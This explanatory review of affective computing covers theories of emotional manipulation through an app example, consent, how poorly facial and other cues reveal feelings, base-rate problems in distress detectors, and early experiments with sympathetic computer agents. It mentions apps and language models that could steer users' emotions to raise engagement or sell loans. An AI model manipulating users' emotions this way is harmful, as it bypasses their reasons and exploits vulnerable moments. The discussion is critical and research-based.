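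Noggle adds that emotions direct attention, and should direct it to what matters for the decision at hand. In one of his examples, a couple, Jack and Jill, are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill's employer may be about to lay people off, and Jack brings this up so that she will be too anxious to argue. Her anxiety about her job is fitting, but it has nothing to do with the holidays. In another example, it's Gretel's turn to choose where to eat, and Hansel sulks so that she will give his wishes more weight than they deserve, which doesn't require giving her any false beliefs.

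By the same standard, Noggle sees no manipulation in describing starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight. A ban on emotional appeals would therefore forbid too much. A health chatbot improves a smoker's judgement if it makes him properly afraid of lung cancer. Soothing a man with chest pains, however, may stop him from calling an ambulance.

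How much a system can control someone's decisions by influencing their emotions depends partly on what emotions are. Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that AI systems can restrict autonomy by manipulating emotions, because emotions influence deliberation about what to do, and this deliberation justifies calling a person autonomous. On the strongest theory she considers, a moral judgement is an emotion, and reasoning justifies it afterwards, so anyone who controlled the emotion would control the judgement. On a milder theory, emotions make a person's values more noticeable, so steering emotions could also help the person act on those values.

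Farina accepts that some people would welcome this. For example, a patient might want an application to steer her away from an emotion that leads her into dangerous behaviour. Farina's argument gives a good reason to take emotional influence seriously, but we can't use it to determine which emotional influence is manipulation, because its first premise already contains the word "manipulate".

On Noggle's account, whether the otter is manipulative depends on which feeling the designers are trying to produce. Suppose Nadia has spent £60 on takeaways. If the designers think she ought to feel a twinge of regret, and the sad otter gives her one, they have moved her towards the ideal. That isn't manipulation, even in the secretly helpful version. But if the otter works because she feels sorry for it, the designers are relying on pity for a drawing, much as Hansel relies on Gretel's sympathy, and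 they are manipulating her for her own good. The loan version is more clearly manipulative, because its designers know that worry about money is a reason not to take out an expensive loan, and they use her worry to sell her one.

The best counterexample to Noggle's account is a sincere advertiser, which the philosopher Gillian Brock put to him. A loans manager, for example, might honestly believe that everyone should borrow as much as possible and that Nadia ought to feel miserable until she does. Since he thinks he is moving her levers towards their ideal settings, he isn't manipulating her on Noggle's account. Noggle accepts this. He says that someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat isn't lying, and that the sincere advertiser may be blameworthy on other grounds. The result is still odd from Nadia's side, because the otter does the same thing to her whatever the manager believes.

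Open pressure is also a problem for the view that manipulation works by causing mistakes. A teenager who nags for a new phone needn't cause a false belief or an unfitting emotion, yet many people would call persistent nagging manipulative. Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, now argues that such pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is a mistake too. In the entry, he leaves open whether this argument will convince anyone.

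Emotional AI raises a further difficulty. If software tries a thousand facial expressions and keeps the one that reduces spending most, perhaps nobody ever formed a view about what Nadia ought to feel.

### Influence that ignores the user's reasons

Klenk's own account handles the thousand expressions better. He defines manipulation as careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if he wants another person to do, think or feel something, uses a method to bring this about, and doesn't care whether the method shows her any reasons she has for doing it. The manipulator needn't hide anything or intend to lead her astray. Janice's father manipulates her if he would have made her feel guilty whether or not the guilt showed her a reason to stay at home.

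Klenk applies this to notifications in the meditation app Headspace. The reminders are manipulative if the developers use them simply to increase engagement, but not if the developers chose them because the reminders show users a reason to meditate.

The secretly helpful otter fails this standard because the company kept whatever reduced spending, whether or not it taught Nadia anything about her finances. The loan version fails for the same reason. The opt-in version can fail too, if the designers chose the otter's face in the same way and merely told her about it. That version would pass if they had chosen a display because it drew her attention to the £60 she had spent on takeaways and what that meant for her deposit.

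Klenk suggested in 2021 that machines might be unable to influence people without manipulating them, because most AI systems couldn't understand causes, let alone reasons. That claim about their ability is out of date, since a current language model can explain to Nadia at length why the loan is a bad idea. But it may choose its words for some purpose other than showing her those reasons, especially if its developers trained it to produce whatever users rate highly.

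Ordinary comfort is the best counterexample. The widow's friend hugs her because he wants her to feel calmer. He hasn't considered whether a hug reveals any reason to be calm, and he would have hugged her whatever the answer. Taken literally, Klenk's definition makes him a manipulator. Klenk expects the objection that his account covers too much, since it also includes many sellers and the parents of small children, and he answers that manipulation isn't always wrong. His answer is consistent, but someone worried about a comforting chatbot still needs a separate theory of when manipulation is wrong.

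Everyone can condemn the loan version except someone who would defend a sincere loans manager. The accounts give different verdicts on the secretly helpful version, and a better definition may not settle the question. Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the encyclopedia describes, thinks manipulation has no strict definition, only typical features such as exploiting psychological weaknesses and having unwanted effects. Barnhill has suggested that agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying what is worrying about a particular influence and asking whether that feature is objectionable. This approach is probably more useful for designers, who in Nadia's case would have to defend the secret timing whatever they called it.

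### Two tests for designers

Cowie discusses a test that Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander proposed in 1999 for persuasive technologies. Under this version of the Golden Rule, developers shouldn't try to persuade users of anything they wouldn't agree to be persuaded of themselves.

This test rules out the loan version if its developers would hate to be talked into such a loan. But as worded, it covers only what the user is persuaded of, not how. The developers of the secretly helpful otter would presumably be glad to be persuaded to save more, so the otter passes.

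The test also assumes that developers resemble their users. Cowie remarks that the Golden Rule is famously a bad guide for judges and masochists, and suggests that it may also be a bad guide for people who love programming. A developer with plenty of savings might find the otter charming, while a user whose mother sulked for days at a time might find it unbearable. The test can be too strict as well. It would forbid an atheist from building a prayer app for believers, since he wouldn't consent to be persuaded to pray. Developers could instead imagine having the user's debts, history and beliefs, but it would be simpler to ask the user.

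Baumann and Döring's 2011 test does refer to the user. Under it, emotion-oriented systems shouldn't take any action that users, as autonomous persons, "do not or cannot endorse". Their main concern was information about people's emotions, which they argued people should control access to and others must not use to exploit their vulnerabilities. The opt-in version passes if Nadia understood the set-up screen. The secretly helpful version fails because she has never endorsed an app that looks for her low moods, even if she would have been delighted with the idea. Changing "do not endorse" to "would not endorse if asked" would fix this, but the company would then be guessing her answer, with a financial interest in guessing yes.

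It's also unclear which of Nadia's opinions should count. On Sunday afternoon she wants the otter to stop her spending, but on Friday night, with a takeaway menu open, she wants it to go away. An influence can also cause the user to endorse it. After six months, a user who has come to love a companion app would probably approve of almost anything it did. Some people can't endorse anything in the required sense. A strict reading of the test would forbid a robot from soothing a woman with advanced dementia, though few people would think a nurse wrongs her by doing so.

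### Consent under the influence

An emotional system can affect the judgement users need to give consent, which is the usual remedy for problems like these. Cowie draws on the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's idea of procedural independence, meaning freedom from influences that subvert a person's ability to reflect and decide rationally. If the otter gazes hopefully at Nadia while she decides whether to keep it, her "yes" is weaker consent than it would be on a plain settings page. Eleven at night after a bad day is also a poor time to ask her.

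Consent also has to be specific. Steinert and Friedrich distinguish between monitoring feelings, influencing them and stimulating them directly. Nadia might let the app monitor her mood to draw her a chart without agreeing to let it use the chart to decide when the otter should cry. Steinert and Friedrich add that the long-term consequences of such technology can be hard for people to understand. One system they describe reads brain signals and plays music that can move a listener from excited to calm. A user can easily agree to that for an evening, but it's much harder to know what she is agreeing to if a machine will regulate her moods for years, because she may gradually come to rely on it for something she used to do herself.

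Under British research-council principles for robotics, which Cowie cites, designers shouldn't use the illusion of emotion to exploit vulnerable users. This is plainly right for a child or someone with dementia, but other people can be vulnerable too. Nadia is a competent adult who is easier to exploit on some evenings than on others, and a system that recognises emotions could be good at identifying those evenings. Excluding children and showing everyone else a consent screen would not solve this problem.

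### If it makes people better off

The obvious defence of the secretly helpful otter is that Nadia ends the year £480 richer. This would be a complete defence if manipulation were wrong only because of harmful outcomes. According to the encyclopedia, few people would accept that view, since paternalistic nudges remain disputed even when they are shown to work.

It gives a harder case, in which manipulation seems to support autonomy. A woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. Many people would say the friend did the right thing overall, but that it would have been better to find another way. Philosophers call such an act pro tanto wrong, which means that something real counts against it even if other considerations outweigh it. Cohen disagrees that manipulation is even typically bad, pointing to the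 small ways people use non-rational influence to put each other at ease.

Nadia's case is weaker than the friend's. The app does serve a goal she chose, but she is in no danger, and the company could easily have used a set-up screen instead. The secrecy would need its own justification, such as evidence that the otter stops working once users know what it's for. Even then, if it stops working because users who understand it would rather not have it, the company has a reason to leave it out.

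Cowie defends the whole field on the grounds that its most obvious function is to give people more good experiences and spare them bad ones, such as the distress that emotionally incompetent machines cause. For utilitarians, who think the basic moral duty is to maximise happiness, affective computing is therefore a directly moral project.

Some critics reply that feeling better has no moral value in itself. Followers of Kant care most about autonomy and rationality. Others think that the happiness worth promoting is eudaimonia, a sense that one's life is worthwhile, rather than hedonia, which is positive feeling. Cowie thinks logic can't settle the disagreement. But Cowie also thinks critics who put no value on feeling better should be pressed to say so openly, because anyone who counts only the risks will conclude that the technology is bad.

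He is right to press them. It would be strange to tell a man who has had his first cheerful evening in months that it was worth nothing. But the loan version produces good feelings too, so granting that they have value doesn't settle much. The otter beams and Nadia relaxes, but in the morning she has an expensive debt. Someone who cares only about happiness has to count the months of repayments as well. And if feelings also help people see what matters, making Nadia feel better about her spending could deprive her of a useful warning.

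### What somebody would have to measure

Whether a secret but beneficial influence wrongs anyone is a philosophical question. Most of the other claims about the otter are factual, but the company's own figures on spending would settle few of them.

On the hidden-influence view, what Nadia understands matters most. Researchers could ask users what they think the otter is for and when it appears, then tell a random half of them the truth. If spending stays as low among the informed users, the company had no need for secrecy. If the effect disappears, the researchers would still have to find out whether those users had learned to ignore the otter or had decided they didn't want it.

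On Noggle's account, manipulation depends on the designers' intentions, which documents and interviews might reveal, but an experiment could show whether the resulting feelings were fitting. Users who regret the takeaways should remember what they spent and how far they are from a deposit, while users who merely pity the otter may remember only its face. For Klenk's account, a study would need evidence from inside the company about why it chose this display over the alternatives.

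Endorsement needs to be measured at least twice, once when the user signs up and again after she has used the system for a while and knows how it works. Averages could mislead. An otter that saves most people £40 a month might make a few anxious users afraid to open the app, and those users are the most likely to drop out before the final survey.

Process harm and outcome harm need separate measurements too. Counting guilt trips in a chatbot's replies shows how often it uses this tactic, but not whether the tactic works. Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how far people changed their beliefs or behaviour, so a low count wouldn't prove that a system was harmless.

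## Accuracy studies: can systems tell what people feel?

The company behind the secretly helpful otter needed software to detect from Nadia's messages when she was tired and low. A firm selling such software would probably quote an accuracy figure, but even if the firm reported it honestly, a buyer might learn little from it about what anyone felt.

*Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) describes how developers usually arrive at an accuracy score. They choose which emotions to look for, collect messages, recordings or video, and have people label some of this material. They train a model to find patterns in the labelled examples, then test it on labelled examples left out of training. If the model gives 850 of 1,000 test clips the same label as people did, its accuracy is 85%.

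The people who label emotions won't always agree. Suppose five of them watch a clip of Nadia frowning at her phone. Three call her angry, one says worried and one thinks she is concentrating. If the developers use the majority label, "angry" becomes the correct answer, and a model that answers "worried" is marked wrong even if Nadia was worried. Mohammad warns that a system trained this way also ends up defining what is normal, because it recognises some ways of expressing an emotion and ignores the rest.

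### Agreement with onlookers

Mohammad separates three things a system might try to infer from a tweet: what the writer feels, what a reader thinks the writer feels, and what the writer is trying to convey. Developers often say they are inferring what the writer feels, but Hernandez, Lovejoy, Picard and colleagues point out in *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications* that the labels often come only from observers. A model trained and tested on such labels can score 85% by agreeing with observers 85% of the time. That would be useful in an app that coaches people for presentations, where the audience's impression matters most, but much less useful for finding out how the speaker feels.

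The obvious alternative is to ask people what they feel, but they forget, and the wording of a question affects their answers. Some find it hard to put feelings into words, and an employee may not be frank with software that her manager installed.

Measuring the body doesn't solve this problem. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, found no objective measure that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. When people are angry, for example, their skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers looking for a bodily signature of anger also have to decide first which participants are angry, usually by asking them or using their own judgement. Barrett and colleagues therefore prefer the word "agreement" to "accuracy". Self-report is still the best check available for most purposes, and a frown is far from enough to show that someone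 who reports feeling fine is wrong.

### Do angry people scowl?

Barrett and her colleagues reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, that people scowl when angry, smile when happy, and make other characteristic faces when disgusted, afraid, sad or surprised. A system can read anger from a scowl only if angry people scowl most of the time (reliability) and people who aren't angry rarely scowl (specificity).

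Reliability was weak. The largest analysis in the review pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. People made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, with averages for individual emotions ranging from 11% to 35%. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match. Specificity was harder to assess because most studies hadn't reported how often the expected face appeared without the emotion. But people do scowl when they concentrate, and they can smile convincingly when they aren't happy.

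Much of the older evidence for the common view came from experiments where people matched a posed face to a word from a short list. Someone who has to choose between six emotions can't answer "puzzled", and when researchers offered such alternatives, people often chose them. A recognition system with six output labels has the same limitation. Results also differ when people can use their own words. Hadza participants in Tanzania called smiling faces happy 44% of the time and scowling faces angry 65% of the time, but they often called frowning and gasping faces angry too. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that is supposed to signal fear.

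Context can also change how a face looks. *Context Reconsidered* uses a close-up photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams in which she might seem to be in a rage. The full picture was taken just after she beat her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. Hernandez and colleagues say that an algorithm would probably label the close-up "anger" and the full picture "excitement", and that neither label would establish what she felt.

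Even people trained to portray emotions vary in how they express them. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotions. The actors made moderately consistent and distinctive faces only for fear, happiness and surprise. People who rated the photographs also gave different answers when they could read the scenario.

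Barrett and colleagues conclude that commercial systems detect facial movements, not emotions. In 2017, the systems matched expert human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, front-facing laboratory images, but all 38 algorithms tested on everyday images scored below 83%. Better software and more data can fix the detection of movements, but not the inference from a movement to a feeling. People scowl while doing a crossword as well as when they are angry, so even a system that detected every scowl could not identify anger from scowls alone.

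### The defence of basic emotions

The psychologist Paul Ekman popularized the basic-emotion view, which holds that each of a small set of emotions has a typical expression, though culture and self-control can modify it. Defenders of this view did not accept the review's conclusion. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* describes a commentary, co-written by Tracy of the University of British Columbia, which argues that facial expressions are meaningful even if they don't match six emotions one-to-one, and recommends measuring the voice, head and body as well.

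Researchers then disputed the numbers. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, ran three new meta-analyses. In studies that looked for the full predicted expression, its average co-occurrence with the emotion was 0.13, where 1 would mean the expression always appeared. Counting partial expressions raised the average to 0.23. The correlation between the intensity of the feeling and the intensity of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial expressions.

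*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) treats the same results as strong evidence for the opposite conclusion. The association is up to one and a half times the size of the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects previously reported in personality and social psychology. The comment adds that Durán and Fernández-Dols's main analyses excluded studies that compared the same person at different moments and studies of "amusement" that could have counted as happiness. Including them would have made the effects larger.

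Both sides can be right about the size of the correlation, because they judge it by different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable in social psychology, where most behaviour has many causes. It means that the intensity of the expression accounts for about 9% (0.30 squared) of the variation in reported feeling. That may be enough for a theorist testing whether anger and scowling are connected at all, but it is a poor basis for a company to judge whether a particular job applicant is angry.

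A much larger study partly supports both sides. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, watching short videos of events such as births, funerals and practical jokes. Participants picked from 34 words to describe what they felt. When the researchers averaged everyone's faces for a given video, they could predict the average reported feeling well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, but predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate.

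Averaging helps because the quirks of individual faces cancel out. A film studio could use this method to learn whether a funeral scene makes audiences sad, but not whether a particular viewer is sad. The researchers also told participants to use their faces expressively, because people in the pilot had reported holding back. In ordinary use, people such as drivers and pupils don't get that instruction, so their faces are likely to be less informative.

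### More signals, and newer models

Systems that combine faces, voices, words and movement might do better than those that use only faces. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) cites research for the claim that such systems now match people, even on naturalistic material. But a system could be as good as people at guessing the label, and both could still be wrong about the feeling.

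The newest models also have some surprising gaps. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AffectSim*, tested 24 model configurations on simulated people whose body movements came from recorded performances of anger, fear, happiness, sadness or a neutral state. They scored each model by macro-F1, which is calculated separately for each emotion and then averaged. For anger, it combines the share of the model's "angry" answers that are right (precision, $P$) with the share of angry episodes that it finds (recall, $R$):

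$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Xing and colleagues tested how accurately models could identify five emotions from movements seen by a robot in a room. Five commercial configurations, including models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, averaged 22.6% from the robot's starting position and 30.8% from a well-chosen viewpoint. The 19 open models averaged 9.9% and 15.6%, respectively. Random guessing would score about 20% if the five emotions were equally common. In a separate check, people who labelled 500 of the movements scored 77.8%. The researchers also built a system that scored 45.5% by learning to move to a better view and using a model adapted to the task.

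These results show that a model can write fluently about fear and still perform close to chance when identifying a frightened posture. They don't show that chatbots are bad at recognizing users' emotions, because the models saw only an avatar's movements and were scored on whether they named the emotion somebody had performed.

A chatbot usually has only text, which may be less of a handicap than it seems. *Language measures correlate with other measures used to study emotion*, published in 2025, found in one dataset that people's words tended to predict their self-reported anger, fear and sadness better than their facial cues did. In two others, facial cues mostly had no significant relationship with self-reports in the expected direction, although problems with the self-report measures may explain this. One possible explanation for the advantage of words is that people control their faces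 more carefully than their language. But they can control their language too, and someone may type "I'm fine" when they are not.

### What emotional-intelligence tests measure

Language models do very well on tests of emotional intelligence. Schlegel and colleagues gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, and ran each test ten times per model. The models averaged 81%. People averaged 56% in the tests' original validation studies, where most participants were students and some were online workers. The researchers tested the models in December 2024 and January 2025, and current models would probably do no worse.

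In two of the tests, the test-taker must identify what a character feels. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The correct answer is relief because the scoring key is based on appraisal theory, according to which people feel relief when something bad ends. A real person in Alfonso's position might dread the supervisor's replacement, but the question includes no information about that.

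The other three tests are about handling emotions. One describes a colleague who has just been dismissed and is crying, ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. The five possible responses represent five styles of managing conflict, such as compromise and avoidance, and a theory of conflict management determines which is correct. In another test, people imagine that they are very irritated with their boss and report what they would think. A person's answer may reveal something about how she deals with irritation, but a language model has no boss, so its answer mainly shows that it can identify the thoughts psychologists consider healthy.

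Full lists of questions for three of the tests were available online, so the models might have seen them in training, but memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people who took new and original versions found them equally difficult, with a correlation of 0.46 between their scores. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions.

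This knowledge is useful to a chatbot, but a test question supplies everything the test-taker needs in a few clear sentences. Nadia's message at eleven at night might just be "whatever, order it". To work out what she feels, a model would need information about the deposit, the £60 of takeaways and how she normally writes. High scores don't show whether it would ask about any of this or make assumptions. Ratings of how empathic a model's replies seem measure something else, because a reply can sound understanding even when it gets the person's feelings wrong.

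### Objections to the categories

Some critics think better measurement wouldn't solve the problem. Katirai's (2023) review of 43 articles, *Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies*, summarises an argument by Luke Stark and Jesse Hoey, who distinguish three views of emotion: as a felt experience, as an evaluative signal tied to what a person thinks, or as a motivating drive. Recognition technology is mostly based on the third view, in a version drawn from Ekman's work that treats emotions as physiological and visible from outside.

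Stark and Hoey consider the choice between such theories an ethical decision as well as a technical one. Suppose interview software labels an applicant hostile, but she says she was nervous. If an emotion is a felt experience, she is the best authority on hers, but if it is a drive that shows in the face whatever she says, the software's reading might seem more reliable than her account. A developer who picks the second theory because it is easier to program has also decided to favor the software's reading over the applicant's account.

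Kirsten Boehner and colleagues made a more radical objection in *How emotion is made and measured* (2007). They argued that people create emotion together, in interaction and within a culture, so a computer can't simply read it as a signal from inside a person. For example, a man might snap at his partner over dinner. She asks whether he is angry with her, he says no, and after ten minutes they work out that he is ashamed of something that happened at work. A detector that reported "anger" at the start would have missed most of this, and announcing its result would have changed the conversation. The objection seems right about cases like this, but it is less convincing about someone terrified of a wasp, who seems to be afraid before anybody discusses it.

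Cowie worries that emotion words carry moral judgements. To say that someone is sulking is to criticise him, and Cowie finds it hard to imagine people accepting that a machine has the right to do so. With anger, the moral question is whether it is justified, but a system may record that a customer was angry without recording that the company had charged her twice. Anyone who reads the record will probably assume she was being unreasonable. Similarly, a graph of a patient's pain could improve the diagnosis but leave out the face and voice that would have moved a nurse to sympathy.

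Mohammad lists fifty ethical considerations for developers, starting with whether to build the system at all. He says machines can never infer someone's true emotional state, and that people can't fully determine even their own. But he thinks machines can infer some aspects of emotion well enough to be useful, much as a translation program can be useful without understanding what a speaker really wants. He also distinguishes between studying groups and judging individuals, the distinction that matters in Cowen's results.

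Researchers in the field have conceded much of this. Hernandez and colleagues propose 12 guidelines, grouped under communication, consent, calibration and contingency. The first is that a system shouldn't present its output as the truth about a user's emotions or judge people. They also warn that developers often test models on people sitting still and facing the camera, then deploy them on people who are older, more active or looking elsewhere. The guidelines are a sensible reply to the charge of overclaiming, but they don't answer Boehner, who would object even to a well-calibrated detector.

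Both Barrett and her critics recommend adding context, but Katirai cites a warning by Vian Bakir and colleagues that systems which gather more contextual data will need more invasive surveillance. The software could make a better guess about Nadia's feelings if it also had her bank statements, her location and her conversations with her sister, but she might reasonably prefer a worse guess to sharing that information.

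### A distress detector in ordinary use

Even a detector that agreed well with self-reports could be wrong most of the time it raised an alarm. Suppose a companion app's distress detector has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of distressed users, and 90% specificity, meaning it doesn't flag 90% of the others. If 2% of users are distressed on a given day, about 84% of its alarms that day will be false.

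Out of 1,000 users, 20 are distressed, and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 980, which is 98 people. That makes 116 alarms, of which 18 are right:

$$P(\text{distressed}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.9\times 0.02}{0.9\times 0.02+0.1\times 0.98}\approx 0.155.$$

The detector classifies 90% of users correctly, but only about 15% of its alarms are correct. A program that never raised an alarm would help nobody, yet it would classify 98% of users correctly.

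The test set can hide this problem. If the developers tested the detector on equal numbers of distressed and calm people, 90% of its alarms would be right. In the app, the same software encounters distress much less often. At a 2% rate of distress, specificity would have to rise to about 98% for even half the alarms to be right. So it matters that so few studies of facial expression reported how often the expected face appears without the emotion.

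Whether 98 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the app does next. If it asks "How are you doing tonight?", most people won't mind. If it calls the police or informs an employer, the same error rate could do serious damage. Separately, the EU bans inferring emotions at work and in education. The two distressed people the app missed may also be worse off than with no detector if their relatives, like Ruth's sister, have stopped checking on them.

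### The duty to certify competence

Cowie argues that developers have a duty to make sure people understand what an affective system can and can't do. He bases this on the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics, which calls for thorough evaluations of computer systems and their risks. He admits that the duty is very hard to fulfil, because an affective system works only in combination with human emotions, which scientists don't understand well, and because people who have spent years on a product don't like to advertise its limitations.

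Cowie compares emotion-detection systems to the lie detector, which many people believed in. Citing a 2003 report by the US National Research Council, he says it was much more likely to stigmatise the innocent than to identify the guilty. He thinks the same could easily happen with systems that monitor employees or listen for distress in phone calls, if those who deploy them don't understand their limits.

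The distress example suggests how this can happen without anyone lying about the machine. When almost everybody who takes a test is innocent, even a fairly good test will flag more innocent people than guilty ones. A certificate that gave only an accuracy figure would therefore be nearly useless. It would also need to show whom the developers tested, where the labels came from, how common the emotion was and how often each kind of error occurred. A buyer whose users were very different from the people tested would need a new test.

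Cowie extends the duty to claims about character, following the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman. Before developers call a system empathetic, they should work out what empathy involves and measure the system against that. By this standard, a score of 81% on five multiple-choice tests supports the claim that a system has knowledge of emotions, but Ruth's app would need quite different evidence before anyone called it caring.

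### Influence without recognition

A system that fails every test of emotion recognition can still change what people feel, because users respond to what it displays. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo criticize researchers for confusing how accurately people read the emotion behind a face with how they respond to its appearance. People's responses don't depend on their accuracy. If AutoTutor mistakes a bored pupil for a confused one and its character looks sympathetic, the pupil still sees a sympathetic face.

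Many caring replies also suit more than one feeling. "That sounds like a really hard day" works about equally well for someone who is sad, furious or exhausted, so a chatbot that can't tell these feelings apart may still make all three users feel understood. Ruth's app could have sent "I worry about you" to every subscriber who mentioned feeling unwell, and she would have relied on it just as much.

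A system's wrong guess about what a user feels might sometimes cause that feeling. Barrett and colleagues report that the emotion words used in an experiment may encourage people to see anger in a scowl. That evidence is about how people read other people's faces, but a tired user who reads "You seem hurt by what your sister said" could plausibly start to feel hurt.

A company doesn't need to know what any of its users feels to influence them in bulk. It could try different versions of the otter and keep the one that led to the most loans, without ever finding out what Nadia felt.

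## Early laboratory experiments with emotional agents

In principle, it is fairly easy to test whether a display of emotion changes the people who see it. Researchers show it to some people, withhold it from others and compare the two groups. They began doing this in the late 1990s with programs that now look very simple. Designers wrote the sympathetic lines in advance, and users mostly picked their answers from a list. This limited the conversations, but the researchers knew what each person had seen, which is harder to arrange with a chatbot that words every reply differently.

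### An apology for a slow game

Klein, Moon and Picard (1999), in *This Computer Responds to User Frustration*, asked 70 people to try out a computer game, with a chance of winning $100. To frustrate half of them, the researchers faked network delays that repeatedly froze the game character while the clock kept running.

After five minutes the game stopped and the computer asked each player some questions. In the "ignore" version, the questions didn't mention feelings or delays. The "vent" version let players report the problem and say how they felt about it. The supportive version asked mostly the same questions as the vent version, but it also responded to the answers. It told a frustrated player that she sounded really frustrated, asked whether that was about right, expressed sympathy, and then said, "This computer apologizes to you for its part in giving you a crummy experience."

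Everyone then played again, without delays, for at least three minutes and up to twenty. The researchers expected people who felt better about the game to play longer. Among players whose first game had frozen, those who got the supportive version played about 16 minutes on average, compared with just under 12 for the ignore version and 9 for the vent version. All three versions used friendly language and took about the same time to complete, so friendly language alone doesn't explain the result.

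Klein and colleagues concluded that a computer can relieve some of the frustration it causes, but playing time is only indirect evidence of relief. Sympathy also lengthened play among people whose game had never frozen. If sympathy worked by relieving frustration, one might expect a larger effect on the more frustrated players. The experiment didn't detect one, though with 11 or 12 people per group it could easily have missed it. Some players may have stayed out of politeness to a computer that had just apologized.

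The researchers had also made the game boring so that nobody would have much reason to continue. The supportive version kept people playing for several extra minutes, but they reported no more satisfaction afterwards than the other players did. A company that makes money from time spent in its app could find this effect useful. Klein and colleagues discussed how it could be misused in a longer paper on the same experiment.

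### Feelings about whom?

*Computers that care* (Brave, Nass and Hutchinson, 2005) separately tested two kinds of emotion in an animated character in a card game. The character could show self-oriented emotion, such as pleasure at its own hand, or empathic emotion, such as pleasure at the user's hand. The 96 participants met a character that displayed one kind, the other, both or neither. The experiment also varied gender, which made eight groups.

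People who saw empathic emotion rated the character as more likeable, trustworthy and caring, and felt more supported. Self-oriented emotion had no such effect, so the benefit depended on whether the emotion concerned the user, not just on an expressive face. Simple emotional contagion doesn't easily explain this, since a character's delight at its own luck should be about as contagious as its delight at the user's. But the effects were all on ratings, which don't show whether users would take the character's advice or whether the advice is any good.

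Empathy worked less well in a competitive game. In *Evaluating Affective Feedback of the 3D Agent Max*, Becker, Prendinger and colleagues had 32 people play the card game Skip-Bo against Max, an animated opponent who grunted and moaned but didn't speak. Each person played against one of four versions. One showed no emotion, and another reacted only to his own play. A hostile version also looked distressed when the user made a good move, and a kind version looked happy for users when they did well and sorry when they seemed upset. Sensors measured the players' skin conductance, which rises with arousal and stress, and the tension in a jaw muscle, which the researchers treated mainly as a sign of negative feeling.

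People who played against the kind Max had the highest skin conductance and the lowest muscle tension, and they tended to rate him as more caring than the hostile version. They also found him more irritating than the hostile or self-centred versions, though the emotionless Max irritated people most. Becker and colleagues think an opponent who is delighted when you are winning is unnatural and therefore stressful.

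That is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. Each version had only eight players. The statistical tests on the sensor readings treated 87 key moments in the games as if each came from a different person, which makes the results look more certain than they are. High skin conductance can also mean excitement. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that a display that helps in one setting will help in another.

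### A month with an exercise adviser

People who like a character for the first half hour may find it annoying within a week. In *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships*, Bickmore and Picard give the example of Microsoft's Office assistant, the animated paper clip. They reason that it must have done well in short tests, since Microsoft released it, yet many people came to hate it. Every earlier study of relationship-building agents that they knew of had lasted a single session.

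Their own experiment lasted a month and began with 101 people who wanted to exercise more. Everyone got a pedometer, an activity log, progress charts and educational pages about walking. One group got nothing else. The other two also had a daily conversation of about ten minutes with Laura, an animated adviser who spoke in a synthesised voice while users chose their replies from menus. Laura discussed only the exercise programme with one of these groups, while for the other the designers added small talk, jokes, sympathy, references to earlier conversations and a closer camera angle.

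Bickmore and Picard hoped that a better relationship would lead to more exercise, because in psychotherapy a good working alliance between therapist and client is associated with better results. They measured the alliance with a standard questionnaire about the bond between the two parties and their agreement on tasks and goals, altering its wording slightly for a machine. For instance, they added "at least in the best way she can" to the statement that Laura understands the user, so that people who knew that computers don't really understand could still answer honestly.

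| Measure | No adviser | Businesslike Laura | Friendly Laura |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond with Laura, day 27 (scale of 1 to 7) | – | 4.33 | 4.64 |
| Liking for Laura, day 30 (scale of 1 to 7) | – | 4.61 | 5.21 |
| Chose "Take care Laura, I'll miss you" over "Bye" | – | 35% | 69% |
| Days a week with over 30 minutes' activity, before the study | 4.08 | 3.54 | 3.74 |
| The same, in the last week or so with the system | 5.32 | 6.25 | 6.22 |
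| The same, two weeks after it ended | 3.08 | 3.88 | 3.67 |
| Steps a day, in the last week or so with the system | 9,052 | 10,435 | 9,523 |

People who worked with the friendly Laura liked her more, reported a closer bond and were keener to continue than people who worked with the businesslike Laura. They didn't exercise more, and they averaged about 900 fewer steps a day, although that difference could easily be due to chance. All three groups became more active during the month and less active afterwards.

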